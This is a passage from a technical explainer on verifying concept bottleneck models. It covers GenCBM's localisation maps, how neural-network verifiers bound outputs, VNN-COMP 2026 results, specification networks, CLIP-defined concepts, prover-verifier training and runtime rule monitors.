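A more direct approach is to show a person which part of the image a concept depends on. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images with a model called GenCBM. The model converts an image into the internal code of an image generator and predicts the concepts from that code. To locate a concept, it shifts the code to strengthen or weaken the concept, generates new images, and marks the pixels that change consistently.

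Fang and colleagues tested GenCBM on 3,611 skin images with seven concepts related to melanoma, and on a collection of more than 224,000 chest x-rays with 14 kinds of abnormality. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted concepts that are present (precision) with the share of present concepts that the model predicts (recall). Unlike accuracy, F1 doesn't count the many cases in which the model correctly predicts that a rare concept is absent. The invented encoder that misses half of bald people has an accuracy of 99% but an F1 of 67%. GenCBM's average F1 was 63% on the skin images and 39% on the x-rays.

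The model applies a fixed rule to the predicted x-ray concepts, calling an image abnormal if it predicts at least one abnormality. It is therefore trivial to prove that a predicted abnormality always leads to "abnormal". But if a concept has an F1 of 39%, either its precision or its recall must be 39% or lower. If recall is that low, the guarantee covers at most 39% of the images that really show that abnormality.

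Showing the location did not improve this, as an ordinary bottleneck model also scored 39% on the x-rays. Fang and colleagues print maps that look more precise than those of other methods, but these are selected examples. They report no localisation score, although the skin images came with expert markings that would have allowed one. The maps also compare one generated image with another, so they can't show details of the original that the generator failed to reproduce. "Verifiable" in the title means that a person can inspect the maps, which is different from a formal proof.

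Better grounding therefore doesn't change the proved property or the measured miss rate, but it can make that miss rate a better guide to new inputs. Suppose one hospital photographs suspicious moles next to a ruler, and the encoder has learned to predict "irregular border" from the ruler. It might miss only 5% of irregular borders on test images from that hospital, but most of them at a second hospital that uses no rulers. Every proof about "irregular border" would still be valid there, but would cover few of the patients it was meant for. With a map that highlights the ruler, the developer could notice the problem before moving the model to the second hospital.

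## Can the neural parts be verified as well?

A test set can estimate how often a concept encoder misses a bald person. Neural-network verifiers are programs that can prove properties of the encoder, because a trained network is a mathematical formula. But these proofs are narrow, and usually show only that the network's output stays the same for every small change to a single image.

"Small" has an exact meaning here. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the changed one, no colour value may move by more than $\varepsilon$:

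$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, each value in the image, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 2, which a person would hardly notice. Many networks still give a different answer after such changes, and an image altered to cause this is called an adversarial example. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore up to 5³⁰⁷² variants within this limit, which is too many to test.

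### How a verifier bounds the output

Suppose a very small network computes a score for "blue" and predicts the concept if the score is positive. Let $x$ be the change to one pixel, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The network has two neurons, each of which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad \text{score} = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

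The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound does not rule out a negative score, because the method allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which no value of $x$ can produce.

Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by bounding each neuron with a straight line in $x$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds the two lines, $x$ cancels, so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 1. The score is therefore at least 0.5, and the network predicts "blue" for every allowed change.

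In larger networks the lines are often too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch-and-bound. Here it could treat $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$ separately. In each case one neuron is 0 and the other is a straight line, so the bounds are exact. The property holds if the verifier can prove it in every case. But each further split can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

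### What sizes verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics card. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on four sets of problems.

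| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers, 30 inputs | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers chosen to include hard cases | not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Verifiers can therefore handle some networks with millions of parameters, but size is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The 100-class networks were trained with the same kind of bounds that the verifier uses, which makes proofs easier. The competition also includes VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters,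 and are about 60% accurate on a ten-class task.

Training a network to be provable lowers its accuracy. The organisers used networks with state-of-the-art training of this kind for the hard cases in the last row. On a standard ten-class task, one of them classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. The verifier proved that the answer stayed correct under all changes of up to 2/255 for 66.0% of the images, and it timed out after 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. A network of the same design, trained and verified for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% of the images correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

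A verifier is also a complicated program that can be wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place gave 94 such answers. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds its calculations, so a verified result may not hold for the running network when a score is very close to the threshold. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that another program can check. A CMR rule memory is much easier to trust in this respect, because a person can confirm by hand that "blue" is negative in all three rules for "apple".

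### Why a verifier can't check for a real stop sign

None of these results proves that an encoder recognises every bald person, or that a car's camera recognises every stop sign. To prove the claim about stop signs, for example, a verifier would need a formula that separates images with a stop sign from those without one.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) explains why nobody can write a formula that defines a stop sign in terms of pixel values. The formula would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour that a stop sign can have in a photograph. Anyone who could write it could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

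Proofs about small changes avoid the problem by starting from an image a person has already labelled. If the photograph shows a stop sign, it presumably still shows one after every pixel value has changed by 2/255. The proof covers this photograph and slightly changed versions of it, but a second photograph of the same sign from another angle needs its own proof.

### Joining a proof about the rules to a proof about the encoder

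A local proof about the encoder can still be useful together with a proof from the memory. Let φ be a conjunction of conditions on the concepts, and suppose the memory proves that "φ implies no". Suppose also that, for one image $x$, a verifier proves that the encoder predicts every condition in φ for all $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Then

$$\underbrace{\varphi\big(c(x')\big) \text{ for all } x'}_{\text{from the verifier}} \quad \text{and} \quad \underbrace{\varphi \rightarrow \neg y}_{\text{from the memory}} \quad \text{give} \quad \neg y(x') \text{ for all } x'.$$

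The argument does not depend on the selector. The answer will still be no if a change to the image makes the selector choose a different rule or flips concepts outside φ. For example, if the memory for a bird species excludes white wings, the verifier has to bound only one of the encoder's 112 outputs, the one for white wings.

For example, the wavy hair proof for the celebrity faces needed to assume that nobody is both bald and blond. For a particular photograph, a developer can replace this assumption with a proof. If the verifier shows that the encoder keeps predicting "bald" and "not blond", all three rules stay false and the model can't answer "wavy hair", whatever the encoder predicts for the other ten concepts.

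A rule is false if any of its conditions fails, so the developer needs to certify at most one concept per rule. Often fewer are enough, because one concept can make several rules false. For example, if the first digit is a 5, every learned rule for "the sum is 3" is false.

The verifier can prove more if different changes are allowed to leave different conditions of a rule unmet. For example, the rule *red* ∧ ¬*square* is false for a square object that is not quite red. Some changes might switch "red" on and others might switch "square" off, so neither concept is stable, but the rule stays false as long as no single change does both. The developer can therefore check, for each rule, whether any allowed change meets all its conditions together. If the verifier rules this out for every rule, the model's answer is "no" under every allowed change.

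A yes is much harder to guarantee, because every condition of every rule has to hold for every change. The sooty albatross rule has 112 conditions, and a single unstable concept is enough to prevent the proof.

### When the answer depends on the selector

If the rules disagree, an adversarial change can alter the answer without altering any concept. In the digit task without concepts for 0 and 1, the pair (3,1) gets the right answer to "is the sum 4?" only because the selector recognises the 1 in the image. A change that made the selector mistake the 1 for a 0 could turn the yes into a no, while the encoder still predicted the same concepts. In such cases, the verifier has to examine the selector as well as certify the concepts.

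In simple cases this adds only a few inequalities. Suppose that rule 1 stays true and the other rules stay false for all allowed changes. The answer is then yes as long as the selector gives rule 1 more than half of the probability. If the selector turns scores $z_j$ into probabilities with the usual softmax function, this is certain whenever

$$z_1(x') - z_j(x') > \log(n_R - 1) \quad \text{for every other rule } j,$$

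where $n_R$ is the number of rules. With three rules, the score of rule 1 has to stay about 0.69 above the other two. The condition is stricter than necessary, but it is linear in the selector's outputs, and verifiers are good at such conditions.

In other systems, choosing between components can make verification difficult. Ladner and colleagues describe a database index in which one network decides which network runs next. The benchmark's designers replaced these networks with a single larger one because the switch was inconvenient or impossible for verification tools to handle. A proof that holds for every rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which rule is selected.

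Soft concepts need bounds on probabilities instead of fixed yes/no values. If the verifier shows that the probability of concept $i$ stays between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the value of rule $s$ can be at most

$$U_s = \prod_{i:\, r_i^{(s)} = P} u_i \prod_{i:\, r_i^{(s)} = N} (1 - l_i).$$

The model's score is a weighted average of the rules' values, so it can't exceed the largest $U_s$, whatever weights the selector assigns. For example, if the rules for "apple" are *red* ∧ ¬*square* and *table*, the score stays below 0.3 as long as "red" stays below 0.3 and "table" below 0.2. Lower bounds work the same way. Both bounds may be looser than necessary, since the concepts need not all reach their extreme values for the same change.

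### Which part of the network the proof covers

Debot and colleagues did not run a neural-network verifier on CMR. For the faces, the main obstacle would probably be ResNet-18, the existing image network that turns each photograph into features, because a proof about changes to pixels has to cover the whole network. One of the two 100-class networks in the competition has almost the same structure, but it takes 32-by-32-pixel images and was trained in a way that makes verification easier. An ordinary ResNet-18 on full-size photographs would be much harder to verify.

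The developer could instead leave out the image network and start from the features. The remaining layers of CMR are only 100 units wide, which is small for a modern verifier. But "all small changes" would then mean small changes to the features, and nobody can easily say which photographs those correspond to.

The competition tests sentence classifiers with a version of this approach that would suit the restaurant reviews. The classifiers' designers generated variants of a sentence that kept its meaning and converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all these points. α,β-CROWN succeeded for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, so neither a proof nor a counterexample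 directly shows how the classifier handles actual sentences.

### Using another network as the definition

Nobody can define a stop sign in pixels, so Xie and colleagues propose using a second neural network, called a specification network, as the definition. If $g$ is a specialised stop-sign detector and $f$ controls the car, the property becomes "whenever $g$ outputs yes, $f$ outputs *decelerate*". A verifier can check this because both sides are formulas.

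The experiments used handwritten digits and ten classes of German traffic signs. Each of three properties was checked for several settings and five sets of trained networks, for a total of 2,200 tasks. A modified version of an existing verifier ran on a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

| Property | Tasks per dataset | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If $g$ detects a class, $f$ outputs that class | 50 | counterexamples, one timeout | all proved |
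| If an image resembles the training data, $f$ is confident about its class | 1,000 | all counterexamples | all counterexamples |
| Two networks give nearly the same outputs | 50 | all counterexamples | all counterexamples |

For the property in the middle row, the specification network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. If the autoencoder reconstructs an image badly, the image probably doesn't resemble the training data, so the property doesn't apply to it.

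Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof, but nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties, and two of the three properties cover every possible image, including random noise. Xie and colleagues think the traffic-sign property held because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. A developer should also check that $g$ can output yes, because otherwise the property is true of any $f$. The networks were tiny, with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons. Xie and colleagues wanted to show that existing tools could verify such properties and made no claim about large networks.

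The same method could be used to verify the encoder that feeds a CMR memory. If a verifier proved that the encoder predicts "bald" whenever an independent baldness detector does, and the memory excludes wavy hair for anyone predicted bald, the model could never answer "wavy hair" for a face that the detector marks as bald. This would hold for all images, without needing a labelled starting point. However, the guarantee would depend on what the detector classifies as bald. If both networks failed to classify men with shaved heads as bald, the proof would still succeed, but it would not cover those men. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the two networks on different data and, preferably, with different designs.

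### Using a language model's sense of a concept

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, define concepts using CLIP, so they do not need to train a detector for each one. CLIP is trained on images with captions and represents both as vectors, or lists of numbers, in the same space. The vectors of an image and a caption that fits it point in similar directions. The researchers define "wheels" as the average direction of several captions about wheels.

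Their specifications compare the strength of two concepts, such as "if the classifier predicts *truck*, then *wheels* is stronger than *ears*". A classifier should satisfy this one if it predicts trucks for the right reasons. To apply such specifications to a classifier other than CLIP, they fit a linear map, with matrix $M$ and constant $d$, from the classifier's internal representation $z$ of an image to CLIP's.

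Comparing two concepts makes the check cheap. CLIP measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions. If $w$ and $e$ are the directions for "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length 1, both cosines have the length of $Mz + d$ in the denominator, so it cancels out:

$$\textit{wheels} > \textit{ears} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (Mz + d)\cdot(w - e) > 0.$$

This is a single linear inequality in $z$. The verifier can work with the representation $z$ and skip the many layers that compute it from the pixels. For the same reason, the proof covers a region of internal representations and gives little information about which images produce representations in that region.

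Mangal and colleagues demonstrated the method on a large image classifier for RIVAL-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes with labelled attributes, from which they drew candidate properties. The proofs depend on how well CLIP's directions match the words and on how well the linear map fits. CLIP can have trouble telling similar shapes apart. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, give circles and octagons as a possible example, which would matter for stop signs.

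### Searching for broken rules

Finding a counterexample often takes much less effort than proving that none exists, but a failed search is not a proof. Most searches look for a small change to the input that alters the final answer. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose searching for changes that make a network violate a rule about concepts, such as *red* ∧ *octagonal* → *stop sign*. They would read the concepts from the layers of an already trained network with linear detectors, which need few labelled examples.

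This position paper has no experiments. It proves that the outputs that violate such a rule are a subset of those an ordinary search counts as wrong, because the concepts must stay on while the answer changes. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect this to make the search more efficient and its results more useful for retraining. The proof doesn't establish the efficiency gain, since a smaller set of violations can also be harder to find. They acknowledge that retraining might also damage the added concept detectors.

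Their distinction between attacks on concepts and attacks on logic is useful for CMR. If the memory proves *blue* → ¬*apple*, no change to the image can make a model with hard concepts predict both "blue" and "apple". To get "apple" predicted for a blue object, an attacker has to stop the encoder from predicting "blue". This may not be difficult. Dankworth and Schwalbe cite earlier work in which small changes misled concept-based explanation tools and altered the concepts inside a network. Predicted concepts are no more robust than other neural network outputs unless someone trains or verifies them for robustness.

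### Games between provers and a verifier

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "verifier" in a different sense. Its verifier, Arthur, is a neural network that classifies an image from a small selection of the image's concepts. During training, two other networks select the concepts. Merlin picks concepts that help Arthur find the right class, while Morgana picks concepts that mislead it. Arthur can also abstain. After training, Arthur uses only Merlin's selection.

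Completeness is the share of images that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's concepts, and soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to make him name a wrong class. The table gives average percentages over 10 or 20 training runs, with two ordinary models for comparison.

| Dataset | Completeness | Soundness | Bottleneck model with a network as last step | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
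| Synthetic scenes, 3 classes | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Synthetic scenes, 7 classes | 97.9 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 83.3 | 99.99 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 67.0 | 99.94 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Photographs with logical class rules | 75.4 | 97.9 | 70.1 | 65.8 |

The method works at a scale that formal verifiers can't approach, and its accuracy is good. On the photographs, part of its lead over the bottleneck model may come from the concepts, because Arthur's model uses CLIP's full similarity values while the bottleneck model uses a sparser version of them. Training against Morgana seems to discourage shortcuts. When 5% of the training images for the three-class scenes lacked a misleading colour cue, the model scored 98.9% on clean test images, against 96.1% for the bottleneck model. When all the training images had the cue, it was slightly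 worse than the bottleneck model.

A measured soundness of 100% means that one trained adversary, Morgana, failed on the test images, and a stronger adversary might succeed. Declining to answer counts as sound, so a model that always declined would also score 100%. A version of the method that selects pixels instead of concepts had a soundness of 96% on the small photographs but a completeness of only 15%. Morgana can't alter the image or the concept values, so soundness also doesn't measure robustness to adversarial examples.

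A theorem links the two figures to how much the selected concepts reveal about the class. It relies on one quantity about correlations between features and another about Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's, neither of which can in general be estimated from data. Turan and colleagues therefore present the theory as motivation and don't compute the bound in their experiments.

A forced answer in CMR is a stronger version of the same idea. Proving something for every rule in the memory is equivalent to letting the worst possible Morgana choose the rule. The proof uses no training or test images, so it doesn't depend on how capable Morgana is. However, many memories force few answers, whereas Arthur can be highly accurate and nearly always sound on typical images.

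### Networks made of logic gates

Another option is to build the neural parts from components that are easier to verify. In a logic-gate network, every neuron is a two-input gate like those in the LogicCBM, and the finished network is an ordinary Boolean circuit. A SAT solver can analyze it exactly, without rounding errors, because the circuit uses no decimal numbers.

If CMR's encoder and selector were such circuits and the selector picked a single rule, a solver could treat the whole model as one formula. In the coloured digit task, *2* → *even* does not follow from the rules alone because the selector might pick the wrong one. A developer could then check whether it ever does. The check would cover every possible image, so it might well find a noise pattern that the encoder classifies as a 2 but for which the selector picks the wrong rule. Xie and colleagues similarly found counterexamples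 for almost all their digit networks.

The LogicCBM uses an ordinary network as its encoder, so it offers no evidence about Boolean encoders. The closely related binary neural networks restrict weights or signals to two values, and the competition includes three of them for German traffic signs. Two keep a few thousand or fewer ordinary parameters and are 95% to 96% accurate. The third has only binary parameters and is 82% accurate, though it also works with the smallest images. A fully Boolean encoder may therefore be less accurate, and even a perfect proof about it would cover only its predictions of a stop sign, because a real stop sign still has no formal definition.

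### Checks while the model is running

A developer can also postpone some checks until an actual input arrives. A monitor checks the predicted concepts and the answer against a list of rules, and it blocks the answer or calls a person if they conflict. Dankworth and Schwalbe point to earlier work that uses rules in this way to flag or correct a network's outputs, including a driving dataset with logical requirements. The monitor guarantees that no answer that breaks a listed rule gets past it, whatever network produced the answer.

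Such a monitor would never raise an alarm for a property already proved from the memory, so it is more useful for checking the assumptions behind a proof. For example, the proof about wavy hair doesn't apply if the encoder predicts both "bald" and "blond", and the monitor can catch this at once. It can also report when the answer for the predicted concepts depends on the selector, so that a person can review those cases.

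A monitor that reads only the predicted concepts can't detect when the encoder marks a bald man as not bald. Comparing the encoder's output with that of a second, independently trained detector could catch some of these mistakes, but it would also raise false alarms.

The verifier could run on each new input and report whether a small change might have altered the relevant concepts. With branch-and-bound this is usually too slow, as the competition allows 100 seconds for each of the 100-class images. Bounds without splitting are much faster but prove less. A deliberately simple competition entry, which searched for counterexamples and then used only such bounds, proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. If an input passes, its prediction is stable under small changes, which is useful against tampering. The prediction can still be wrong, because a misread digit would also pass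 if the encoder misreads all slightly changed versions of it in the same way.
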